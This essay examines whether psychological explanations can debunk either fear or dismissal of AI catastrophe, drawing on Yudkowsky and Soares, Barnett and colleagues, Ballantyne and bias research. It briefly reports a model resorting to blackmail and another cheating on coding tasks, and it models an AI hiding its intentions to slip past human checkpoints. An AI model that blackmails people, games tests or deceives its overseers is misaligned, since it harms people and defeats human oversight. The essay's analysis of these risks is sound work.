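In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", partly because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Many capable AI systems were available to test by 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known believers still hadn't made their theory testable. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they mention that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

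Their essay is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with goals very different from ours. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train their AIs to act friendly and many different goals could produce friendly behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They say a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines.

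In reply, S.K. points out in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing AI can take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking now, whereas the coworker could poison the cookies today. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that some dangers won't appear until AI systems are very capable, but that people can still examine the reasoning that predicts them.

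A defender can also point out that whether a prediction is testable depends on what the other side predicts. If one person expected AI to keep improving and another expected it to stall, events could have proved the first one wrong. But if two people expect the same progress and disagree only about how it ends, nothing that happens before the end will favor either of them, so the lack of a test is as much a problem for the optimist as for the pessimist.

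People can sometimes predict how something will end without predicting the stages in between. They know that an ice cube left in the sun will melt, even if they can't say which corner will go first. But they know this because they have seen ice melt before and because the theory of heat has passed many other tests. Barnett and colleagues want the theory of alien goals to pass some tests too.

Yudkowsky and Soares do list some observations in an online supplement, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings and so don't show that AIs have alien goals. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but the second of the five steps requires only that an AI's goals differ from what its makers wanted. As another reader pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also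 be a disaster.

The charge of unfalsifiability is about evidence, so it would apply equally if Yudkowsky and Soares had never felt any dread. If a dangerous AI is just as likely to behave in a friendly way as a safe one, then the friendliness of today's AIs is no evidence either way, and the theory's supporters need other grounds for their confidence.

Both sides have to treat evidence consistently. Suppose a model is 60 percent likely to misbehave in a test if the danger is real, and 40 percent likely if it isn't. Misbehavior then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and good behavior multiplies them by two thirds. A believer who counts the failures as evidence has to count the successes against her view. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues can't count the good behavior of today's AIs against the theory while also claiming that the theory is compatible with any behavior.

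The objection becomes psychological when someone uses it to explain why believers don't change their minds. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they compare the book's methods to theology, though they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders. A person whose dread kept her belief in place might well reconcile it with every new result. But today's results might also hardly affect the belief of a calm person whose theory is about machines that nobody has built yet. A critic could tell them apart by asking each beforehand which results would lower her estimate of the risk, then checking whether it falls when those results come in.

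### When a reader can't check the arguments

A reader who can't judge the five steps herself is in the same position as the programmer's neighbor. If she accepts the programmer's 33 percent, she is relying on five separate judgments that fear or social pressure may have affected. She can reasonably trust the figure less if she has good evidence that this happened to the programmer or to the group the programmer learned from. It isn't enough that people in general rationalize, because that applies equally to anyone else she might ask. Under Vavova's independence requirement, her evidence also can't be that 33 percent sounds ridiculous.

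She can still look up anything public that the programmer mentions, such as a test in which a model cheated.

It is harder to say how far she should lower the estimate. One person who replied to Sempere, an employee of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, found the believers' arguments fairly persuasive but lowered the resulting probability to about 5 percent because of worries like Sempere's. Another reader asked why people chose one in twenty instead of one in a thousand, and suspected that 5 percent just meant they couldn't rule catastrophe out. The 80,000 Hours employee also noted that if listeners always discount what believers tell them, believers have an incentive to give more extreme numbers.

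The reader could look for people who came to the subject in a different way instead of guessing at a discount. Sempere wanted to know what people concluded from working with advanced AI, although he worried that the safety community had already influenced many of them. He also suggested checking whose ideas had best predicted AI progress. A reader can do this without understanding the five steps, if people wrote down their predictions beforehand. A good record would be a reason to trust someone about the first step, but a much weaker reason to trust them about the fourth.

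## Do similar explanations undermine those who dismiss the danger?

People who fear an AI catastrophe also give psychological explanations for their opponents' views. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, six speakers argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on AI safety, for example because researchers find the risks too unsettling to face. Two speakers blamed the fear of AI on fiction and culture, and one blamed it on male status anxiety.

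Suppose the programmer has a brother who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She tells him that he only thinks so because the alternative is too horrible. Kahane's pattern of argument can be applied to any belief, so she, like her own critics, has to show that horror explains his view, that it would have led him to it however dangerous AI was, and that he has no better reason for it.

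### The giggle factor

Many people laugh when they first hear that AI might kill everyone. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, reports in its guide *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people laughed on camera at the White House the first time someone raised the subject there. If those who laughed then rejected the idea because it sounded bizarre or like fiction, before weighing the evidence, they had an absurdity reaction.

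Astronomers once had this trouble with asteroids. In the early 1990s some of them wanted governments to search for asteroids that might hit Earth and work out how to deflect one. The idea sounded like the plot of a bad film, and they complained of a "giggle factor" when they raised it. But they had good evidence. Geologists had just identified a huge crater in Mexico, left by the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. People took the subject more seriously after July 1994, when astronomers around the world watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer. In a 2022 test, it changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

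The giggling was a poor guide to the danger, because the asteroids were on the same orbits before 1994 as after. But the astronomers' warning didn't mean that an impact was likely soon, and the search has found no large asteroid on course to hit Earth in the next century. Someone who laughed in 1990 and expected no such impact in his lifetime was probably right about that, and wrong only in thinking that nobody needed to look.

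We also can't infer from one case how often ridiculed warnings turn out to be right. People remember the ones that did, but hardly anyone keeps a list of the ones that were wrong.

The brother may say that an AI catastrophe sounds like *The Terminator*. That film would have come out in 1984 whether or not the machines of the 2030s turn out to be dangerous. Its existence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it's no reason to dismiss the danger or to expect it. Yudkowsky points out that storytellers follow rules unrelated to reality, such as filling a scene with vivid detail, even though every added detail makes a forecast less probable. He also suspects that films in which someone saves the world make people complacent. So even if we knew that films had shaped the brother's opinion, we couldn't tell from this alone whether they had made him too worried or not worried enough.

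### Is strangeness a sign that something is false?

The brother has a better defense than the film. Most claims that sound like science fiction are false, so he can reasonably start with a low probability for a new one. Suppose he starts at one in a thousand, then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. He should move up to about 5 percent. Someone having an absurdity reaction never weighs the evidence. If the brother got to 5 percent and then lowered it because the idea sounds strange, he would be counting the strangeness twice, which is a different mistake.

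His starting probability should depend on what makes the claim strange. A perpetual-motion machine is strange because it contradicts laws of physics that have passed many tests. A computer that could hold a conversation seemed strange in 1990 mainly because nobody had seen one. An AI catastrophe is also strange mostly because nobody has seen one, which is a much weaker reason for doubt than a conflict with well-tested laws.

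It's also hard to tell whether someone rejects an idea because it sounds absurd or because they have thought it through. Pinker, who gave his arguments at length, calls most doom scenarios preposterous, and Marcus calls them absurd fantasies. People use these words for ideas they have rejected by argument as well as for ideas they refuse to consider.

If absurdity reactions do hold people's estimates down, then hearing the arguments should raise those estimates, mostly among people who hadn't heard them before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports results from a Harvard event that fit this prediction. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent gave a higher estimate afterward and none gave a lower one. Among self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and 20 percent gave a lower one. But newcomers are easier to persuade of most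 claims, including far-fetched ones. The event was built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose coauthor, Nate Soares, also cowrote the study. Only 89 people answered both surveys, and no comparison group attended an event on a book arguing the opposite.

### Looking around the room

Some people who seemed dismissive may have kept their worries to themselves. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, recalled, "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, found it extremely hard as late as 2018 to get academics to agree on any acknowledgment of the risk, because they were afraid of looking weird. That fear explains what they were willing to endorse publicly, but not what they believed.

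Their silence could still have affected what other people believed. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from the 1960s in which smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When two other people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. The usual explanation is partly that people hope someone else will deal with the problem, and partly that each person sees the others looking calm and decides that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the same thing may happen when people ask why nobody is doing anything about a danger to humanity.

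If the brother is calm because his fifty coworkers are, and they are calm because of one another, then their calm is worth little more as evidence than one person's. The same is true of the fear of the ten programmers who were all frightened by one film. But this explanation of calm fits 2015 better than 2026, because someone who looks around for a worried person now will probably find one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

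### Liking AI

The affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risks and benefits by feeling, should make people who like AI think it safer. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) reports the two original experiments. In one, people who had to judge quickly showed a stronger tendency to rate useful things as safe, which makes sense if people rely on their feelings when they have no time to think. In the other, information about either a technology's benefits or its risks changed people's ratings of both.

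When Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment, reading about a technology's benefits lowered its rated risk by an average of 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Reading that the technology was less useful was expected to raise its rated risk but lowered it by 0.14 points, the only result that went against the predictions. So these experiments are better evidence that enthusiasm makes people complacent than that disappointment makes them afraid. The effect is modest, though, and couldn't by itself make someone who gives a catastrophe even odds dismiss it.

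Yudkowsky thinks he once made this mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the most benefit from AI, and he writes that it "gave me not the least anxiety". After studying the subject in detail, he expected about the same benefits but worried most about the technologies with the greatest potential benefits. He compares this with a study of financial analysts, who tended to judge unfamiliar stocks as having either high returns and low risk or low returns and high risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, in line with economic theory. On this account, liking AI would mislead the brother most while he knows little about it.

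*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. Statements rated riskier on average tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. This looks like the affect heuristic, but the correlation is across statements, not across people. The statement rated riskiest was that criminals misuse AI, which people can recognize as both risky and of little use without relying on a gut feeling. Participants were also rating the risk to themselves over ten years, which is very different from the risk of human extinction.

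*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) put the same statements to 119 academic experts on AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average ratings were 19 for risk and 15 for benefit, while the public's were 35 and −5. A debunker can say that the experts rate AI as safer because they have made it their career and are fond of it, and the experts can reply that they know more about it. We would expect these averages in either case.

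Polls on how people use AI have a similar problem. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, Americans said whether they saw AI as just the latest in a long line of technological advances or as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society. Among those who use generative AI every day, 71 percent chose the first view, compared with 35 percent of those who never use it. Using AI may have made people calmer about it. But the same gap would appear if some people avoided AI because they already thought it dangerous, and 64 percent of all respondents planned to avoid it for as long as they could.

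Comparing countries gives the opposite result. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that fear about the future tended to be higher in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But the fearful people in those countries could be the nonusers, so this isn't a refutation. A more direct difficulty comes from *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, which cites growing evidence that people often rate AI as both very useful and very risky. They couldn't do so if both ratings came from a single feeling.

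In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) argues that AI doesn't feel frightening enough. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and he thinks most people would turn it down. Yet when a safety researcher at Anthropic gives a similar figure for AI, people carry on as before. Wiggins suggests that the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while people think of AI as something that helps with everyday chores. That may be part of the explanation, but the thought experiment stipulates the 10 percent risk, whereas the figure for AI is one researcher's estimate that many other people reject, so even someone with no feelings about either technology would treat the two cases differently.

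### Optimism bias

The brother may just be an optimist. In 2018, Critch listed biases that could lead AI developers to release a dangerous system without realizing it. One was optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. Many famous experiments on bias had recently failed when other researchers repeated them, so he tried to choose effects that had held up. He also listed the illusion of control, which is expecting more personal success than the odds justify, and the mere-exposure effect, which is growing fonder of something by seeing it often. An engineer might come to trust a system just because they work with it every day.

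Critch supported some of these choices with reviews that pooled many experiments, 53 on the illusion of control and 208 on mere exposure. Pooling helps less than it seems to, because if researchers published their successes but not their failures, a review of the published work will overstate the effect. The 208 experiments all date from before 1988, long before psychologists began to take this bias seriously.

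Most of the evidence for optimism bias is that people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, get divorced or crash a car, but the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that rational people could give the same answers. Suppose that 10 people in 100 carry a gene that gives them a 91 percent chance of a disease, and the other 90 have a 1 percent chance. The average risk is 10 percent. If everyone knows whether they carry the gene, 90 people will correctly say that their risk is below average, and a researcher who only counts how many people say this may wrongly conclude that the group is too optimistic.

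The usual finding also doesn't fit extinction well. It is that people think they are safer than others, for example as drivers, but nobody can expect to be one of the lucky ones if everybody dies. Critch avoids this difficulty by applying the bias to developers, who may think their own system is safer than their competitors'. This version is much less relevant to the brother, who doesn't build AI.

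### Two hundred thousand birds

Another bias on Critch's list is scope neglect, in which people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims. In the best-known experiment, which Yudkowsky describes, people said how much extra tax they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The same happens with human lives. When researchers multiplied the number of deaths blamed on chlorinated drinking water by 600, the amount people would pay to prevent them quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

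Yudkowsky thinks people react differently to extinction than to other very large death tolls. He has noticed that people who would never hurt a child hear about the end of humanity and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks people associate the phrase "end of the world" with myths, prophecies and films, and that when they hear it they switch to "a different mode of thinking", in which they no longer see deaths as bad or believe that predictions need expertise. He calls this only an anecdotal observation. When he wrote, in 2008, nobody had done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

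In a later survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight social issues. We would expect this result if he were right, but also if respondents thought extinction was unlikely this century and had more immediate worries, such as hospital bills.

Like probability neglect, both of these mostly affect how much people care. If the brother says that even a real risk of extinction isn't worth any money, his sister can fairly bring up the birds. But scope neglect can't explain why he puts the chance at one in a million. Critch himself thought it could lead people to overestimate a risk as easily as to underestimate it.

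Research on people who live on flood plains may suggest a better explanation for the brother's number. Many of them refused flood insurance even when it was heavily subsidized. They seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Humanity has never gone extinct, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance that it will. This would affect what they believe, not just what they care about. Still, a good record is sometimes real evidence. Humans and their ancestors have survived asteroids for millions of years, which is strong evidence that a fatal one is unlikely this year, but we have no such record with machines more capable than people.

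### What Bengio didn't want to think about

Yoshua Bengio worked on AI for decades before he began to warn that it could be catastrophic. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he asked himself why he had taken so long. He said it is hard on the ego to accept that your life's work might be very dangerous, and admitted, "I didn't want to think too much about it". He thought the same was probably true of others.

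This is motivated reasoning, or at least motivated avoidance. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Yudkowsky cites, when people do look at the evidence, they ask whether it allows them to believe something if they want to believe it, and whether it forces them to if they don't.

Bengio's account is better evidence than a stranger's diagnosis, because he is describing his own mind and the description isn't flattering. But he gave it after he had changed his view, and people who have changed their minds tend to look for what was wrong with them before, whether they have become more worried about AI or less. Valentine suspects that pain from infancy may lie behind some of the despair about AI. Each man's explanation may be true of himself without being true of anyone else.

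Bengio also said that he had avoided the question, rather than studied it and got it wrong. Leading AI researchers who never looked into the danger ten years ago would have been calm whether or not it was real, so their calm was not evidence of safety. The views of researchers who looked closely and still weren't worried deserve more weight.

PauseAI goes further than Bengio. It says people call the AI safety movement a cult or a marketing trick because these beliefs are comforting, and that the "correct explanation" of the warnings is that AI is in fact dangerous. Like Bulver's mother, PauseAI assumes its opponents are wrong and then explains why they hold their view, so a critic who doesn't already accept the danger has no reason to accept the explanation.

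Alexander tested the charge of commercial motive by looking for people who believed in the danger but had nothing to gain. The same test can be applied to people who dismiss it. Pinker hasn't spent his life building AI, so Bengio's explanation doesn't apply to him. Marcus and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are well-known critics of the AI industry, and Swoboda and colleagues note that Gebru has questioned how much serious attention these worries deserve. People can therefore dismiss the danger without being motivated by pride in their own work on AI, though such pride may well influence some of them.

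People may also take their opinion from their political side. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. AI had changed in the same way for both groups, so something else, such as different news sources or party loyalty, probably affected at least one of them. The poll doesn't show which. Liberals may have picked up a fear from one another, or conservatives may have learned to dismiss a danger they would otherwise have noticed.

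Motivated reasoning probably affects people less than psychologists once thought. Yudkowsky relied on experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which students who read balanced arguments about gun control and affirmative action became more extreme in the views they already had. But Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no such backlash. People on both sides tended to move a little toward whatever evidence they were shown. If the brother is like them, wishful thinking may make him slower to change his mind, but a good argument can still influence him.

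### The case against the brother

The programmer still has to connect one of these mechanisms to her brother. General biases such as optimism bias and scope neglect are the least useful for this, because they are supposed to affect nearly everyone. Only 25 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they weren't concerned about AI threatening human survival, and such widespread biases don't explain why he is in that quarter and she isn't. They might lower everyone's concern, including hers, but then she can't use them against him in particular. Something specific to him, such as a job that depends on AI, would be more useful.

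She also has to show that the process is off-track. This is plausible for wishful thinking, since people hope to survive whether or not AI is dangerous. It's less clear for the comfort that comes from daily use. Someone who has given an AI system ten thousand tasks and never seen it do anything alarming has learned something about that system, even if he can't list the tasks. His comfort is like the unease of an engineer who has watched AI systems get around their instructions. Both have real experience of today's AI, and both have to guess how far it applies to much more capable machines.

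Most of all, someone who explains a skeptic's dismissal psychologically has to address his arguments. If he says only that the danger is silly, he may not have any. Field found that many skeptical experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. But other skeptics have reasons that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as Pinker's point that a designed mind needn't want to dominate, or Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the theory of alien goals hasn't passed any tests.

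The three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine differ in how much they would help him. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is causing now. Even if this is true, it doesn't affect how likely extinction is. Another is that the real danger is human failings, which AI only amplifies, but people can cause a catastrophe with AI too. The argument that would help him most is that people could step in at many checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe.

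Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have a 60 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system at each. If the checkpoints fail independently, the chance that the system gets past all five is only about 1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that it can hide its intentions well enough to pass every checkpoint, the chance that it gets past them all is at least 5 percent, however many there are. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the machines and institutions involved, so the brother's feelings are irrelevant to this disagreement.

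Pinker complained that believers in AI catastrophe pile one dubious assumption on another, but skeptics can do the same. Yudkowsky warns about arguments that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could kill everyone.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects that commentators dismiss a risk as improbable without asking how improbable it would have to be before we could safely ignore it. His objection doesn't depend on any psychological explanation of why they dismiss it.

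The physicist Enrico Fermi once made the same mistake. When Leo Szilard suggested in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium might make nuclear weapons possible, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Yudkowsky uses this as a warning about experts who consider a possibility too remote to investigate. In Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi then asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. Rabi told him that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

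The brother's one in a million is a much better answer than Fermi's, because one could at least argue that a risk that small can be ignored. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, and a one in a thousand chance means eight million. Whether either is small enough to ignore depends on what we could do about it and what we would give up by doing it. A precaution that removed a tenth of a one in a thousand risk would save 800,000 lives on average. The same precaution against a one in a million risk would save 800, which might not justify delaying a technology that could cure diseases.

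But he would have to be extraordinarily sure. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people had to pick the more common of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right only 90 percent of the time. Forecasting AI is quite different from comparing causes of death, but there's no obvious reason why people should be better at it. Suppose the brother has an argument that AI is harmless, and he allows a 5 percent chance that it contains a mistake he hasn't noticed. If the risk would be 10 percent in that case, his overall estimate should be at least 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times what he said.

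This reasoning has limits, because anyone can make up a story about the end of the world and then demand to know how the listener can be so sure it's false. Nobody can guard against every such story. The brother can fairly ask how AI differs from a warning someone just made up, and his sister should be able to answer with evidence, such as how fast AI has improved or what it has done in tests. He can also answer Price's question. He might put the chance at one in ten thousand, explain how he got that figure, and argue that slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it prevented. His sister could then dispute his figure or his argument about deaths without needing a theory about why he believes them.

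## If both sides can be debunked, what is left?

Suppose the programmer shows that her brother calls the danger negligible because he can't bear to think about it, and he shows that she calls it serious because she is frightened. The two explanations may not cancel out, and even if they did, a neighbor who has listened to both would be wrong to conclude that the odds of catastrophe are fifty-fifty.

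### Unequal biases

One bias may be stronger than the other. Her fear may account for her whole estimate, while his wish for comfort only nudged an opinion he had formed by reading. In that case the neighbor learns nothing from her word but still learns something from his. (It could just as easily be the other way round.)

The biases may also affect different people. Pride in one's work can explain calm only among people who build AI, and pressure from worried friends can explain alarm only among people who have such friends. After the neighbor sets aside everyone to whom either explanation applies, he may have many more people left on one side.

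Finally, the biases may distort different judgments. Suppose the programmer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent but, because of probability neglect, would be just as alarmed if it were a hundred times smaller. Her brother puts it at one in a million because of optimism bias. Probability neglect is a reason to ignore how alarmed she is but not to doubt her estimate, while optimism bias is a reason to doubt his. So if the neighbor wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, the two diagnoses don't cancel out.

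### Back to the starting point

If the neighbor learns that neither sibling's opinion depended on the facts, he should go back to what he believed before they spoke, as he went back to 5 percent when he learned that the programmer was only frightened. He has no reason to go to 50 percent. Someone who says 50 percent whenever he knows nothing would have to give a 50 percent chance to AI wiping out humanity in 2040, and the same to 2041 and 2042. Those chances add up to 150 percent, which is impossible because it can happen in at most one of those years.

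Averaging the two estimates is no better. If the programmer says 33 percent and her brother says one in a million, the average is about 16.5 percent, but that figure comes entirely from the two opinions the neighbor has just decided to ignore.

The neighbor may feel that he has no starting probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, so the share of faces with a star is between one in six and four in six. Reporting that range is more informative than guessing a half. The neighbor could likewise give a range for AI risk, though he would still have to decide what to do about it.

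The siblings also disagree about the starting point. He may say that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so he starts with a probability close to zero. She may answer that no earlier technology could make its own plans, so the record of those technologies is little help. They could disagree about this even if both were calm. After the neighbor has discounted both of them as witnesses, he still has to settle this question and look at the evidence about the machines.

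### What it takes to call an opponent biased

So far we have assumed that the siblings' diagnoses are correct. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what would entitle either of them to make one. He focuses on people who, when someone equally clever and well informed disagrees with them, avoid changing their minds by deciding that the other person is biased.

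The crudest way to reach that verdict is to assume that one's own view is correct. The programmer would reason that she is right, so her brother is wrong, and since he is neither stupid nor ignorant, he must be biased. Anyone could use this argument against any opponent, including one who knew far more, so it can't be a good one.

A better argument that the other side is biased starts from overwhelming evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space and still say the earth is flat, and bias may well be the best explanation. But Ballantyne thinks we seldom have evidence this strong in the disagreements we care about. Nobody has comparably strong evidence about what superintelligent machines will do.

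Some people rely on their own good character instead. They reason that if one person in a disagreement must be biased, and they know that they aren't, it must be the other person. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defended something like this on the grounds that he had more self-knowledge than many other academics, though he admitted that it made him sound "like a bit of a jerk".

The most promising method is to point to a specific influence on someone's judgment. Suppose you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a high-school music contest. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming yours is correct, because parents tend to overrate their own children. But if he is also a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favoritism, you can no longer assume he is biased. To use this method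 properly, you need good reason to think that the influence distorts this kind of judgment and that it applies to this person. You also need to have looked for anything that might offset it.

If the programmer wants to treat her brother like Aksel's father, she has to do all of this. Besides knowing that he works for a company that uses AI, she needs evidence that such jobs make people underestimate the danger, and she should ask whether he knows something from his work that she doesn't.

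### The bias blind spot

People are not good at this, partly because they see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

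Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, so 30 students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates. They rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85. The gap was smaller, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But if the students had judged correctly, there would have been almost no gap, because a class can't on average be less biased than its average member. A survey of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport gave similar results.

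The students weren't simply flattering themselves, since they rated themselves no better than their classmates, and if anything slightly worse, on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings because the essay is late or their hands shake, but they can't feel most biases. When Pronin and colleagues told other participants how a bias could have inflated the self-ratings they had just made, those who had rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

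Intelligence doesn't seem to prevent the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think you are less biased than other people. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure it and found that the scores were distinct from measures of intelligence and decision-making skill. People with a larger blind spot paid less attention to advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias. So although Pinker and Alexander are both very clever, that is no reason to trust what either says about the other's psychology.

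### When the argument turns on its user

According to Ballantyne, the blind spot undermines Fumerton's method most directly. The programmer may conclude that her brother is the biased one because she finds no bias in her own mind, but she would probably find none even if she were badly biased. Ballantyne compares her to a pilot who may be short of oxygen, like the one in Schoenfield's example. Such a pilot needs an oxygen detector, because checking the fuel calculation again won't reassure her.

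He gives a good example of how little people notice. Early in the last century, scientists studying the effects of altitude sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Two of them had planned to stay for an hour at very low pressure, but onlookers saw them turn blue and shake, and opened a tap to let air in. One barely legible note from inside the chamber reads "some bastard has turned tap".

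Pointing to a specific influence is safer, but the blind spot threatens that method too. The programmer may have a poor theory of what biases people. She may explain her brother's behavior by his character when his circumstances explain it better, as we assume that a cyclist who crashes is reckless when he may just be late. She is also unlikely to look hard for anything that might have corrected his bias, because she already thinks he is wrong. In one study that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the American president than supporters did. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, likewise traces much of the asymmetry to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from our own.

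A skeptic who explains someone's fear of AI catastrophe psychologically also risks having the same explanation applied to her own view. If she argues that he believes what his friends believe, he can ask whether her friends shaped her doubts too.

This leaves her worse off than if she had never tried to explain his view. She was using the diagnosis to avoid taking his disagreement seriously. If she can't support it, the fact that an intelligent, informed person thinks she is wrong gives her some reason to be less confident. The same is true of her brother if he can't support his diagnosis of her. Ballantyne concludes that people should be less confident in some of their controversial beliefs. He doesn't say how much less, and philosophers disagree about whether people must always adjust their confidence when someone equally intelligent and informed disagrees with them.

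Correcting for one's own bias is hard. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first opinion, but this can backfire, because someone who struggles to think of objections may take the struggle as a sign that there aren't any.

### Diagnoses that hold up

Ballantyne still thinks you can discount some people as biased, such as Aksel's father and climate scientists whom the oil industry pays to deny that people are changing the climate.

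What makes these cases easy, I would suggest on his behalf, is that anyone could have made the diagnosis beforehand.

A stranger who had heard neither the music nor the father's opinion would have told you not to rely on a parent's verdict, and would have said the same about Kirsten's mother.

Some diagnoses in the dispute about AI can meet this standard. A founder who says his company's product is safe has a fortune that depends on people believing him, and anyone can look up his shares, so his claim deserves caution. A fundraiser's warnings of extinction deserve similar caution if the charity raises money by making them. But a critic who attributes a stranger's fear of AI, or dismissal of the danger, to a fear of death usually has nothing comparable to look up.

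A recording of the contest, though, would be just as informative if Aksel's father had made it.

### Does debunking debunk itself?

A critic's belief that other people's fears have psychological causes has psychological causes too. If having such causes were enough to discredit a belief, he would have to give up his own.

In *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), the philosopher Richard Chappell raises a more careful version of this problem while defending the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. He argues against the principle that people should give up a belief if its causes are insensitive to the truth and they have no independent grounds for expecting it to be accurate. He points out that this principle is itself an abstract philosophical claim. Whether it is true makes no difference to what happens in the world, so its truth can't cause philosophers to accept it.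 They also seem to have no independent grounds for thinking they would get such a claim right, so by the principle's own standard they should give it up.

A reader replied with a story about a wobbly man in a late-night pizza line who said he had seen in a vision with angels that the world was about to end. The reader asked whether the man could defend himself by saying that it doesn't matter how much meth he had taken. Chappell answered that the meth is indeed irrelevant, because a vision of angels is poor evidence that the world will end tomorrow, whatever caused the vision.

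That works for angels but not for sources we normally trust, such as McBrayer's gas gauge. A full tank isn't strange, but the driver should doubt a reading of "full" once she knows the gauge's wire is cut.

The reader thought that a good answer to skepticism has to reject enough debunking arguments to preserve justified beliefs, but accept enough to challenge the many foolish beliefs that people hold sincerely.

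Vavova's principle offers such a course because it doesn't require people to prove that their beliefs are reliable, the demand that causes the trouble in Chappell's example. A person can apply the principle to itself without having to abandon it, unless someone produces good reason to think it is mistaken.

Unlike an abstract principle, the critic's claim about a particular person's fear can also be tested against evidence. A researcher could test whether frightening people with a film about a shipwreck affects their beliefs about AI, and change his mind if it doesn't.

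General skepticism doesn't follow from the blind spot either. The studies give people reason to doubt their judgments about who is biased, and so to be less confident about disputes in which they relied on those judgments. They give no reason to doubt plane accident rates or a public record of what an AI system did in a test.

### Eight weeks of argument

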